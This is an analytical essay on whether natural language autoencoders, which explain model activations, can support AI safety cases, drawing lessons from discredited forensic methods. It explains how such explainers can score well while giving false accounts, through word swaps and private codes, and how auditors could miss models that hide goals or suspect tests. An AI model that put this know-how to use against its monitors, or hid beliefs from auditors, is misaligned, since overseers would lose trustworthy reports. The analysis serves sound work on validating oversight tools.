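Testing an explainer requires a statement that could be wrong and a record to check it against. For statements about beliefs, this means using model organisms. But if auditors treat every mention of suspicion as a discovery and every missing mention as a sampling accident, no result can count against the explainer.

Peer review gives outsiders a chance to find faults in the design, as Šekrst and Geld did with NLAs. But to check a particular finding about a proprietary model, outside researchers would also need the model's activations and the explainer, and the developer controls access to both. Rule 707's draft note addresses this problem in its questions about independent evaluation and research licences.

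*Daubert* sets no maximum error rate, and a single overall error rate for an explainer would be of little use. An explainer could be right about nearly everything it writes and still miss most hidden goals, because most of what it writes is about the topic of the text. A reviewer needs the miss rate and the false-alarm rate for the kind of statement the safety case relies on.

To provide standards, a developer could write a protocol before the audit that fixes which layers and tokens the auditors read, how many descriptions they generate for each, which wording counts as a report of the fault, and who decides borderline cases. Without a protocol, auditors can run an explainer repeatedly and quote the most convenient description.

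General acceptance is the least useful factor at present. NLAs became public only in 2026, and many of the people best qualified to judge them also build them. Relying on their opinion has some of the same weakness as relying on lie-detector operators to judge lie detection. Acceptance also has to be for a stated use. Even if researchers broadly agree that explainers produce helpful leads, that isn't evidence that they accept the lack of a report as proof that a fault is absent.

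### Where a safety case differs from a trial

A trial usually concerns a past event, and the tyre in *Kumho Tire* stayed the same while the experts argued about it. In a safety case, developers predict how a model will behave in future situations, and they keep updating the model. So even a valid reading of today's activations supports only part of the claim, and the developer has to argue separately that the explainer's findings will hold in deployment.

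The Supreme Court observed in *Daubert* that scientists can revise their conclusions indefinitely, while the law must resolve disputes finally and quickly. A judge cannot postpone a verdict for years to wait for a good validation study, but a developer can postpone or limit a release, although competition makes this costly. Lack of time is therefore a weaker excuse for relying on an unvalidated explainer than for relying on an imperfect forensic method.

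A trial differs from a safety case mainly in having an opponent. Under *Daubert*, a court can hear shaky but admissible evidence because the other side can cross-examine the expert, present contrary evidence and ask the judge to instruct the jury. A safety case usually has no opposing side, and the company that wrote it also judges it. The senior managers who could veto a training run under OpenAI's proposal are OpenAI employees, and METR reviewed Anthropic's reports at Anthropic's invitation. A developer that adopted the courts' threshold for admitting evidence without their procedures for challenging it would have a much weaker check than a court has.

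Safety reviewers could arguably do without a threshold. Judges screen evidence partly to protect jurors, and they often screen less strictly when they sit without a jury, because the same person then decides both admissibility and weight. Safety reviewers also decide both, and many of them are specialists, so they could look at everything and give each item the weight it deserves, as Assurance 2.0 does with its grades. But an explainer's fluent output is hard to disregard after reading it. Reviewers who set their conditions beforehand are less likely to find reasons afterwards for believing a description they like.

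The courts' standard of proof would in any case be too low for a finding of absence. Take the imaginary explainer from the earlier sections, with its miss rate of 20 per cent and its false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Suppose that reviewers are 51 per cent confident that it works on the model under review, which would be enough for a court, and that if it does not work, it never flags anything. The probability of seeing no flag is then

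0.51 × 0.20 + 0.49 × 1 ≈ 0.59

if the model suspects a test, and

0.51 × 0.95 + 0.49 × 1 ≈ 0.97

if it does not. The likelihood ratio for a missing flag falls from 4.75 to about 1.6, which is hardly any evidence. A flag keeps its ratio of 16, because on these assumptions only a working explainer produces one.

Excluding evidence also has different consequences in a safety case than in court. When a judge excludes unreliable evidence, the party that offered it is worse off. If reviewers excluded every report from an unvalidated explainer, they would discard warnings as well as reassurances, and discarding the warnings would help the developer. A threshold for safety cases should therefore apply only to reports that support the claim of safety. Otherwise, a developer would have a reason to leave its explainer unvalidated, since it could then dismiss any alarming reports.

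## Why were accepted forensic methods later discredited?

American courts admitted several forensic methods for decades before anyone measured how often they were right. In 2005, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the field, and a committee of scientists, lawyers and forensic practitioners carried out the study. Its report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (National Research Council, 2009), concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence consistently to a particular person or source. The committee found few published studies of whether the methods worked, and standards that were often vague and unenforced. In reported criminal cases, judges nevertheless rarely excluded or restricted the prosecution's experts, and appeal courts routinely upheld decisions to admit their testimony.

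The methods went wrong in different ways, and a check that would have exposed one failure could easily have missed another.

### Microscopic hair comparison

Examiners compare hairs by mounting them on slides and looking at features such as colour, pigment distribution and the medulla (the core of the shaft). If a hair from a crime scene has the same features as a suspect's, it could have come from the suspect or from anyone else whose hair shares them. Nobody can say how many people that is, because there are no accepted statistics on how common the features are. The National Research Council also found no uniform rule for how many features must agree before an examiner may declare a match.

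Juries often heard much stronger claims. Santae Tribble was 17 when an informant linked him to a killing in Washington, D.C. The only physical evidence was 13 hairs on a mask. According to Mental Floss, an FBI analyst testified that one of them matched Tribble's "in all microscopic characteristics", and the prosecution told the jury there was "one chance in 10 million" that it was someone else's. The jury convicted him in 1980. DNA tests in 2012 showed that none of the hairs was his and that one came from a dog.

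Hair comparison was already routine in criminal cases by the time of Tribble's trial, and courts kept admitting it because it was generally accepted. The highest courts of Connecticut and Delaware still called it generally accepted in 2005 and 2007. An independent test, mitochondrial DNA analysis, exposed the problem. Mitochondrial DNA survives in hair shafts. The FBI made testing it a routine part of its hair work around 2000, and the results began to contradict the microscopic comparisons.

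Tribble was one of three men whose exonerations led the FBI and the Justice Department to review old cases with a defence lawyers' association and the Innocence Project, which seeks to free wrongly convicted people. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) reports the first results. The government had identified nearly 3,000 cases, and the FBI had reviewed about 500. In 268 of them, an examiner's trial testimony had helped to incriminate a defendant, and in 257 of those (96 per cent) the testimony contained erroneous statements. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such errors in testimony or in laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, nine of whom had already been executed, and the FBI found errors in 33 of these death penalty cases.

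The reviewers read transcripts and did not re-examine the hairs, so the figure of 96 per cent measures how often examiners overstated their findings, not the error rate of hair comparison itself. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) describes two of the main errors: stating or implying that a hair came from one person and no other, and attaching a statistical weight to the match. A further error was to cite the number of hairs or cases an examiner had handled as evidence that the match was more certain. The Los Angeles Times (2015) cautioned that there may still have been other evidence of guilt in cases with such errors.

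The best numbers on the comparisons themselves come from Houck and Budowle (2002), *Correlation of Microscopic and Mitochondrial DNA Hair Comparisons*, which reviewed 170 examinations of hairs that the FBI Laboratory had received between 1996 and 2000. Examiners had associated 80 hairs with a known person, and DNA excluded that person in 9 cases, or about 11 per cent. (The 2009 report gives 12.5 per cent for the same counts.) This is the share of reported associations that DNA showed to be wrong, not the false-alarm rate, which would require knowing how many hairs from different people the examiners had compared. It is also a minimum, because relatives on the mother's side share mitochondrial DNA, so the test could miss some wrong associations.

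### Bullet lead

Comparative bullet-lead analysis failed even though its measurements were good. Investigators used it from the 1960s when they had no gun to test, or when a bullet was too damaged to show barrel marks. An FBI examiner took three samples from each bullet and measured the concentrations of seven elements, including antimony, copper and silver. For each element, the examiner calculated a range of two standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the ranges for a crime-scene bullet and a suspect's bullet overlapped on all seven elements, the bullets counted as "analytically indistinguishable", and the examiner would testify that they probably came from the same source. Some examiners even told juries that the bullets came from the same box.

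The FBI estimated that this procedure would produce one false match in 2,500 comparisons, and in 2002 it commissioned an outside review. The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) found that the FBI had used the best available instrument and chosen suitable elements. The committee wanted better statistics and quality control, but its most damaging findings concerned how manufacturers make bullets.

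Smelters melt down old car batteries in pots that can hold 100 tons of lead. According to the National Research Council, bullet manufacturers may then remelt the lead, add scrap, cut it into slugs and collect slugs from several machines in the same bin. A volume of lead with a uniform composition can yield anything from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, enough to fill between 240 and 700,000 boxes of 50. The bullets end up in even more boxes than that because manufacturers mix them before packing. The FBI's own research had found as many as 14 distinct compositions in a single box. Two separate batches can also have the same composition by coincidence, and nobody knows how often this happens.

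The committee also could not obtain data on where manufacturers' ammunition ends up, so no expert could calculate how likely a stranger in the same town was to own matching bullets. A jury needed to know how many other people could have fired a bullet of the same composition. The figure of 1 in 2,500 was of little help because it described how often the measurement would fail to distinguish two bullets of different composition.

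Courts had understandable reasons to trust bullet lead analysis. It used modern instruments, and the FBI's response to the review, *National Academy of Sciences Releases FBI-Commissioned Study on Bullet Lead Analysis* (2004), cited about 50 peer-reviewed articles in its support. But an article can show that an instrument measures antimony accurately without showing how many people own bullets with that much antimony. Most of the people who pressed this point were statisticians and metallurgists outside the FBI, and one of the most prominent, William Tobin, had retired from its laboratory. By then, according to Science News' *Forensics on Trial*, the FBI had used the method in some 2,500 investigations since the early 1980s, and prosecutors had presented the results at trial in about 500 of them.

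The FBI suspended the tests after the report. In 2005, a New Jersey appeals court rejected the method and reversed a murder conviction. In *FBI bullet test misses target*, Post (2005) expected that hundreds of other cases could follow. The FBI spent more than a year revising its protocol, then permanently abandoned the method in September 2005. It still defended the underlying science, but conceded that neither scientists nor manufacturers could say definitively what a match meant. Two years later, after journalists raised concerns that this news had not reached the right people, the FBI (2007) announced another round of outreach on old cases.

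### Bite marks

Forensic dentists who identified attackers from bite marks assumed that everyone's front teeth are distinctive and that skin records their pattern accurately. In an influential early ruling, *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court admitted a comparison between a suspect's teeth and a wound on a victim's nose. The court acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks, but it let the evidence in because the jurors could look at the casts and photographs and judge for themselves. Later courts cited the ruling as though it had settled whether the method worked.

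Arizona juries twice convicted Ray Krone of a 1991 murder after experts matched his uneven teeth to marks on the victim. In 2002, after he had spent ten years in prison, part of that time on death row, DNA evidence implicated another man.

The National Research Council found no adequate accuracy figure for bite-mark comparison. Bite marks change as skin stretches, swells and heals, and the available guidelines did not specify how to decide whether a mark matched a set of teeth. In controlled comparisons, experts differed widely and produced a high percentage of false matches. Yet in a survey, most forensic dentists said they believed bite marks could identify a person. The council still thought it reasonable to assume that the method could sometimes rule out a suspect.

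A later review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, rejected even the modest role that the committee had left for bite-mark analysis in 2009. In its final report of 2023, NIST found no adequate support for the idea that the pattern of a person's front teeth is unique, that skin records it consistently, or that examiners can analyse the mark accurately enough to include or exclude a suspect.

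### The Mayfield fingerprint

Fingerprint comparison has a much better record, so its best-known error is more instructive. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI, whose database returned 20 candidates. One was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner wrongly concluded that the print was Mayfield's, a second examiner verified the identification, and a supervisor agreed.

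In April, the Spanish police reported that they had compared the prints and disagreed. The FBI stood by its conclusion, called it a 100 per cent positive identification in a sworn statement, and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed outside examiner also confirmed the match, but on the same day the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI apologised to Mayfield, and the government later paid him $2 million.

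The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2006 that the two prints were unusually similar, partly because a search of millions of prints is good at finding lookalikes. But the examiners had also reasoned backwards. Once they had found some common features, they began to see details in the blurred Madrid print that they had first noticed in Mayfield's. The second examiner already knew what the first had concluded, so his agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. By the time of the Spanish objection, the FBI knew that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case. One examiner later admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical after the objection if Mayfield's background had been different.

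The National Research Council cites an experiment on this kind of influence by Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006). They gave five experienced examiners a pair of prints that each had judged to be a match about five years earlier, and told them it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Only one examiner repeated the original verdict. Three now said that the prints did not match, and one could not decide. Five people are too few to show reliably how often this happens, but the experiment shows that examiners can judge the same prints differently on a second occasion.

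Fingerprint comparison still has value, and a correct fingerprint identification cleared Mayfield. But the FBI had presented the method as practically infallible. Its experts had even testified in other cases that the method had an error rate of zero, because they attributed any mistake to the examiner rather than the method. This distinction doesn't help a defendant, because the evidence depends on both.

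### Why DNA profiling survived

DNA profiling had some of the same weaknesses when American courts began to use it in the late 1980s. In *People v. Castro* (1989), a New York murder case, a commercial laboratory reported that blood on the defendant's watch matched the victim's. The geneticist Eric Lander examined the data for the defence and found that the laboratory had not followed its own rule for declaring a match. Experts from both sides then met without the lawyers and agreed that the data were not good enough. The judge barred the evidence of a match but was willing to admit the tests to show that the blood was not the defendant's.

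The statistics came under attack as well. Laboratories calculated how rare a profile was by multiplying the frequencies of its parts, which is valid only if the parts are independent. In 1991, the geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl objected that people often have children within their own ethnic group, so a profile that is rare in the whole population may be more common in the suspect's. Other geneticists thought the effect was small. After two reviews by the National Research Council, in 1992 and 1996, the recommended practice was to correct for it. If a person has inherited the same variant from both parents, and the variant has a frequency of p, the simple calculation gives p². The corrected version is

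p² + p(1 − p)θ

where θ measures how much the groups within a population differ, and is usually about 0.01. For a variant with a frequency of 5 per cent, the correction changes the estimate from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 336. This is slightly more favourable to the defendant.

Laboratories also tightened their protocols and moved to a technique that reads a standard set of sites. The result was a precisely specified series of steps with known limits of confidence, which the National Research Council held up as the goal for all forensic methods. DNA evidence still goes wrong when a laboratory contaminates a sample or has to interpret a mixture from several people. But by the mid-1990s, hostile experts had examined its main assumptions and its practitioners had changed their procedures in response.

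DNA profiling had an advantage over the older methods because it came out of academic genetics, where many scientists understood it well enough to criticise it and did not depend on it for their careers. The National Research Council also credits steady federal funding for academic research. Hair examiners and forensic dentists worked in fields with few ties to universities, and hardly anyone outside those fields had reason to study whether they were right.

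### Five causes, and their equivalents for explainers

The most basic omission was to put a method into use without testing it on samples whose true source was known. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, describe how examiners offered their experience instead. They reprint a judge's caricature of a witness who claims an error rate of zero because every defendant he testified against was convicted. Even a real test can mislead if it yields only one overall score. The 2009 report describes a neural network for comparing hair whose makers gave its accuracy as 83 per cent. It wrongly called 12 per cent of the pairs from different people the same, and missed 44 per cent of the pairs from the same person. Since there were only 9 pairs from the same person among 81, a program that always answered "different" would have scored 89 per cent. *With an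 explainer, the equivalent would be to rely on audits in which its descriptions seemed plausible, without checking it against model organisms.*

Hair and bullet-lead examiners also claimed more than they had measured. The examiner in Tribble's case could at most say that two hairs looked alike, and the bullet-lead chemists could say that two pieces of metal had similar compositions. More accurate measurements would not have repaired either argument, because the missing information was about how many other people's hair or bullets would have matched. *An auditor would make this mistake by reporting that a model intends to deceive when tests have shown only that the explainer can identify the subject of a text.*

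Once a few courts had admitted a method, others treated the question as closed. Albright and colleagues call this the "snowballing effect of legal precedent". In 2003, a federal appeals court declined to keep fingerprint evidence out until more research was available, on the ground that this would "make the best the enemy of the good". That was defensible for fingerprints. The same attitude was much less defensible for bite marks, where the early rulings had no evidence of accuracy behind them. *A developer would repeat the error if it justified using an explainer in one safety case by pointing out that reviewers had accepted it in an earlier one, for a different model.*

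Examiners often knew which answer their colleagues or the police expected. The Mayfield verification is one example, and bite-mark experts commonly compared a wound with the teeth of the suspect whom the police had supplied and almost nobody else's. Some practitioners argue that background information makes their conclusions more accurate. Against this, Albright and colleagues cite modelling by William Thompson in which a lower threshold for declaring a match, of the sort that irrelevant information can induce, markedly raises the risk of convicting an innocent person. Some laboratories now withhold such information. Houston's also slips mock evidence with known answers into the ordinary workload, so that examiners don't know when they are being tested. *An auditor who already suspects a model of deception could similarly read through dozens of ambiguous NLA descriptions and settle on the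 phrase "a deceptive response" as confirmation.*

The last cause was that practitioners did most of the validation themselves. Barry Gaudette, a hair examiner with the Canadian police, did much of the early statistical work on hair comparison. In 1974 he and a statistician published a study of 861 hairs from 100 people, which the National Research Council describes, but its probabilities later proved unreliable. Critics objected that the conditions were idealised and that the examiner might have been biased. Gaudette's follow-up study added only three more examiners, and a 1990 study by two other researchers, which reported no false associations, had only two examiners.

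Insiders can produce valuable evidence, as Houck and Budowle did while working on the FBI's own cases. But they presented their result as support for hair microscopy, noting that DNA had excluded "only 9" of the 80 associations. The 2009 committee cited the same nine as an illustration of how imprecise the method was. Outsiders are useful partly because they may notice that a reassuring number is not reassuring. *For an explainer, the risk is greatest when one developer trains it, writes the benchmark, grades the answers and keeps the activations to itself.*

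### Could the methods still provide leads?

Defenders of the discredited methods reply that critics have judged the methods by a standard they never had to meet. They argue that a hair examiner who associates a hair with the wrong person has not necessarily made a mistake, because the two hairs may really look alike, just as two people may have the same blood type. In their view, the error is treating the resemblance as an identification. Houck and Budowle argue that microscopy and DNA testing complement each other. Microscopy can sometimes distinguish the hairs of relatives whose mitochondrial DNA is identical.

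For hair, the reply is largely right. The 2009 committee agreed that microscopy could help to exclude suspects and to choose which hairs to send for DNA testing. Microscopy works in this role because a better test follows it. If an examiner picks the wrong hair, the DNA result corrects the mistake before anyone goes to prison, and only a test is wasted.

The argument is weaker for bullet-lead analysis. The National Research Council accepted that a match makes it somewhat more likely that two bullets came from the same volume of lead, and that a mismatch might help to clear a suspect. But investigators had no more accurate test to confirm a match, and the FBI eventually decided that the results were not worth the expense. NIST's findings leave the argument with hardly any support for bite marks. An investigative lead is useful only if following it succeeds more often than following a guess,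 and nobody has shown that this is true of leads from bite-mark comparisons.

Excluding suspects also depends on the method recognising a true match when there is one. The hair-comparison network that missed 44 per cent of the pairs from the same person would have wrongly cleared many guilty suspects.

A lead can do harm even if investigators call it only a lead. A database first suggested Mayfield as one of 20 possible matches. After the examiners had settled on him, his background made the match look more convincing, although it had no bearing on whose finger had touched the bag. An explainer's report could influence an audit in the same way if auditors then interpret the model's ordinary behaviour in light of the report.

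Explainers can therefore be defended as a source of leads only to the extent that auditors can check those leads afterwards. Researchers could read the faulty training conversations behind the Russian reply, but no equivalent of a DNA test exists for a report that a model privately believes it is being tested. Such a report may remain an unconfirmed lead for as long as the model is in use.

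## Does accurate reconstruction show that an explanation is true?

DNA testing eventually gave hair examiners a way to check their conclusions. The nearest equivalent for an NLA is the reconstruction score, which developers can compute for every explanation. If a high score showed that an explanation was true, developers could use it to validate even statements about beliefs and intentions.

### What the score measures

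The verbalizer turns an activation h into text, and the reconstructor turns the text into a new vector ĥ. Training adjusts both models to make the average squared distance between the two vectors as small as possible:

L = E ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here E denotes the average over many activations, all rescaled to length 1. Because L is hard to interpret by itself, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares L with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

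FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average produced an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor produced an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs for Anthropic's models typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of the reward-based stage.

The reconstructor receives only the text of the explanation, so if it rebuilds a particular activation accurately, the information it needed must have come through that text. This is why a high score can look like proof that the explanation is true. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the announcement of the method, treats an explanation as good if it "leads to an accurate reconstruction". The explanations also became more informative as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. Another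 model that read them could answer more questions about the source text and the target model's behaviour, although some gains were small.

This reasoning shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that the reconstructor interprets the text as an English reader would.

### Swapping two words

Suppose an NLA describes one activation as "the model thinks this is a test" and another as "the model thinks this is real", and both descriptions are true. If we then change the verbalizer to swap the words "test" and "real" in its explanations, and change the reconstructor to swap them back first, the reconstructor works from the same sentences as before. It produces the same vectors, so the FVE does not change. But an auditor who reads the explanations will believe that the model mistakes tests for real use and real use for tests.

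Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that this works for any rewriting that someone could exactly undo. Write AV for the verbalizer, AR for the reconstructor, σ for the rewriting and σ⁻¹ for its reversal. Applying them in turn, from right to left, gives

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The rewriting cancels out, so any score that depends only on the input activation and the output vector is the same for both NLAs. A second proposition is that how well a person or model can tell true explanations from false ones depends on whether they interpret the words as the NLA uses them. No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a reader will be able to tell the difference.

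The proof shows that an NLA can score highly while giving false explanations, but not that training is likely to produce such an NLA. Denamganaï accepts that the score and the usefulness of the text may still be correlated in trained NLAs. There is some reason to expect this, because training starts from ordinary English summaries and penalizes drifting too far from that starting point. But this evidence that words keep their usual meanings comes from how the developer trained the NLA, so a safety case would need to cite the training, rather than an FVE of 0.8, to support that claim.

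Denamganaï also tested two released NLAs for private conventions by giving each one's explanations to the other's reconstructor, which had never trained with that verbalizer. For the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the original. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better on some tests, which suggests that it and its verbalizer had developed conventions that the outside reconstructor did not share. Readers had trouble telling true accounts from similar false ones with both NLAs, so private conventions cannot be the only cause.

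### Identifying an activation without describing it

An explanation can also mislead when every word has its ordinary meaning. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two claims, that a state becomes active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation. If so, deleting the second does not reduce reconstruction accuracy. Replacing it with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, reduces accuracy only as much as the new words happen to shift the vector.

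They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, in which researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers suspected that the model first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin". When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If their account had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed to Sacramento. A reconstruction score doesn't test an account this way, because it doesn't depend on what the model does next.

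The NLA's developers ran their own interventions. In the explanation of the carrot couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the resulting vectors to the target model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead. In another experiment, the target model was told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steering the model in the same way made it more likely to give an odd number.

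Šekrst and Geld agree that the edited words identify states that affect the output. But they object that the second result would look the same whether the state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain answer. The steering results are still better evidence than the score, because they could have come out differently. However, these results support only the explanations that the researchers tested, and a high FVE does not extend that support to other explanations.

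### Starting from false explanations

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, showed that explanations can score well on reconstruction without being true. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. For the first stage of training, Claude wrote the usual summaries for one NLA and was told to make every statement false for the other. The second NLA began the reward-based stage with an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the first, but finished at 0.68, compared with 0.70.

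Its explanations remained almost entirely false. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 0.7 per cent of the claims in them plausible, meaning true of the source text, compared with 7.6 per cent for the ordinary NLA. The ordinary NLA's figure had fallen from 21 per cent at the start of the second stage while its reconstructions improved.

In another experiment, the researchers ended every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared from the explanations within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Training evidently removes words that take up space without helping the reconstructor, but nothing in the score removes false words that do help it.

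Zhang and Turner offer two hypotheses about how false text can allow such accurate reconstruction. One is that a few true fragments account for most of the accuracy. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text still reached 0.67. The other is that the falsehoods vary with the source text in a pattern the reconstructor can learn.

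Their experiments used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made plausible claims far more often. Yet its FVE was only 0.61, so ranking these explainers by reconstruction would have put the most truthful one last.

### Evidence that the explanations carry ordinary meaning

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested directly whether their verbalizer was hiding information in its wording. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled the bullet points or translated the text into French, then gave the result to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not widen as training went on. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found much the same with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and also tried blanking out words:

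| Change to the explanation | Share of the reconstruction score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Masking function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Substituting synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffling the words | 37% |
| Masking content words | 4% |

In these NLAs, the reconstructor relies mostly on what the words mean rather than on their exact form. Translation would probably have exposed a mechanical swap of "test" and "real", because a rule for two English words does not cover their French equivalents. But it cannot expose a statement that is simply false, because the French version makes the same false claim.

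Two other rewrites substantially lowered the FVE of Anthropic's NLAs. One compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictions. The researchers reasonably attribute the drop to lost information. The second result also suggests that some of the useful information was in statements that contradicted each other, which cannot all have been true.

The best evidence that truth affects the score comes from a deletion test, in which the researchers removed one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the source text worsened it more than removing unrelated false claims. Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any individual claim.

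Šekrst and Geld think the test measures how close a claim is in subject to the source text, rather than whether it is true. If a passage is about one Korean king, a false claim about another still moves the vector to roughly the right place because the subjects are similar. True claims help most because they are usually the closest. The data fit this reading as well as the more favourable one. The test also covered only claims about the source text, not claims about what the model believes.

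Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the training objective does not require readable text. They also warn that enough optimisation would probably turn the explanations into text that only the reconstructor could decode, though they have not seen this happen after a proper first stage. The verbalizer could also score well by copying the source text. They see some verbatim quotation, but it does not dominate.

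### Changing one claim at a time

An auditor usually cares about one sentence in an explanation, whereas the score applies to all of it. Dingeto therefore audited 1,517 specific claims made by the released Qwen NLA about ordinary web text. For each claim, a language model replaced the stated detail with a false alternative and left the rest of the explanation alone. Dingeto then measured how much the reconstruction suffered:

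Δr = r(original) − r(one claim changed)

The score r is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect reconstruction, and the NLA's original explanations averaged 0.84. Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" if changing it lowers r by more than a set threshold. About 2 per cent of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 1.6 per cent at 0.10 and 4.2 per cent at 0.02. Nearly all the claims could therefore have been changed, one at a time, with almost no effect on the score.

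The result depends on careful editing. The language model used for the audit made valid edits 99 per cent of the time. Another model that Dingeto tried did so only 68 per cent of the time, mostly because it also rewrote surrounding material, and this made grounding appear about seven times as common.

The 2 per cent figure is a lower bound because reconstruction is not very sensitive to single details. In a control where the activation was known to encode a particular topic, a related test recovered it only 28 per cent of the time. A claim can also be true even if it is "ungrounded", meaning that the reconstructor does not use it.

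The comparison between details and general subject is more robust. Probes recovered specific facts from these activations only about a third as well as they recovered the general subject of the text. Much of the detail was apparently missing from the activations, so the verbalizer must have supplied it from elsewhere. The score of 0.84 is a sound measurement, as were the FBI's measurements of antimony in bullets, but it mostly reflects the gist of a passage and gives little support to any particular detail.

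### Private codes

Nobody knows exactly what an activation from web text contains, so Dingeto also trained small models on artificial stories. Each story filled in a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, in that order. The NLA read an activation from the middle of the story, after the first three details but before the last two.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation placed her at a market with a mirror and predicted that she would paint. It still scored 0.94 for reconstruction. Changing "Mia", the only correct detail, lowered the score by just 0.01. Changing "market", "mirror" and "paint" lowered it by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14. The reconstructor was relying on three false words, including one about an event that the target model had not yet reached.

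Dingeto calls such wording a private code and found private codes in all five runs of standard training. The verbalizer and reconstructor had converged on wording that worked for reconstruction, without being trained to hide anything.

To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto used a second reconstructor that had never trained on the pair's explanations. In the slots that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims stayed grounded. If the new reconstructor had merely been worse at reconstruction, fewer true claims should have stayed grounded too.

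A developer could run this check on a production NLA by training a second reconstructor and reporting both scores. A large gap would be a good reason to distrust the explanations. A small gap would show that the explanations do not depend on a code specific to the original reconstructor, but they could still be false, as they often were in the Qwen NLA. The results on artificial stories show that standard training can produce such codes, but the stories are far simpler than real text, so the results do not show how common the codes are in large models.

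### Does further training make explanations more accurate?

If better reconstruction required truer explanations, false claims should become rarer during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their NLAs stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs on three open models and tracked an index that combines unsupported or contradicted claims with writing defects. The index rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models.

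Part of the disagreement comes from what the two groups counted. Anthropic's researchers also saw writing quality decline but reported it separately. However, unsupported claims became more common in the open models, and Zhang and Turner saw a similar deterioration in one of the same models. The studies also used different target models, training data and judges, and no one has published a comparison that holds these constant. The rate may stay flat in Claude but rise in smaller models. Neither study found a fall in the rate that would suggest training on reconstruction makes explanations more truthful.

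Other useful properties can also get worse while reconstruction improves. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B throughout training on auditing-style tasks and simpler diagnostic tasks. Every result improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less useful for identifying the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, possibly because this information contributes little to reconstructing the activation and other material crowds it out.

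Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding truth directly. For the last 50 training steps, a language model checked the explanations against the source text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones, which made the explanations substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, an easy way to avoid false claims. The checks also covered only claims that the model could verify from the source text.

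### A richer reconstruction target

Lek and colleagues propose changing what the reconstructor has to do. An ordinary reconstructor must commit to a single vector, so some accurate information earns no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and an explanation correctly says that it is horizontal. Two possibilities remain, but they point in opposite directions and their average is zero. If μ is the average of the activations compatible with an explanation, and all vectors have length 1, the lowest achievable expected error is

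2 − 2‖μ‖

This equals 2 both with and without the word "horizontal", so the verbalizer gains nothing by including it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, which it uses the explanation to help denoise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to identify the original as "right". The verbalizer's reward depends on how much its text helps across many levels of noise, from almost clean to almost unrecognisable.

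On all three models, Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful as an ordinary NLA's for answering questions about the text and the model's behaviour, and they contained fewer unsupported claims and writing defects. For Gemma-3-12B, 61 per cent of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary NLA, which is still far too many for an auditor to accept a claim unchecked. Lek and colleagues relied on automated judges and caution that other differences between the runs may explain some of the effect.

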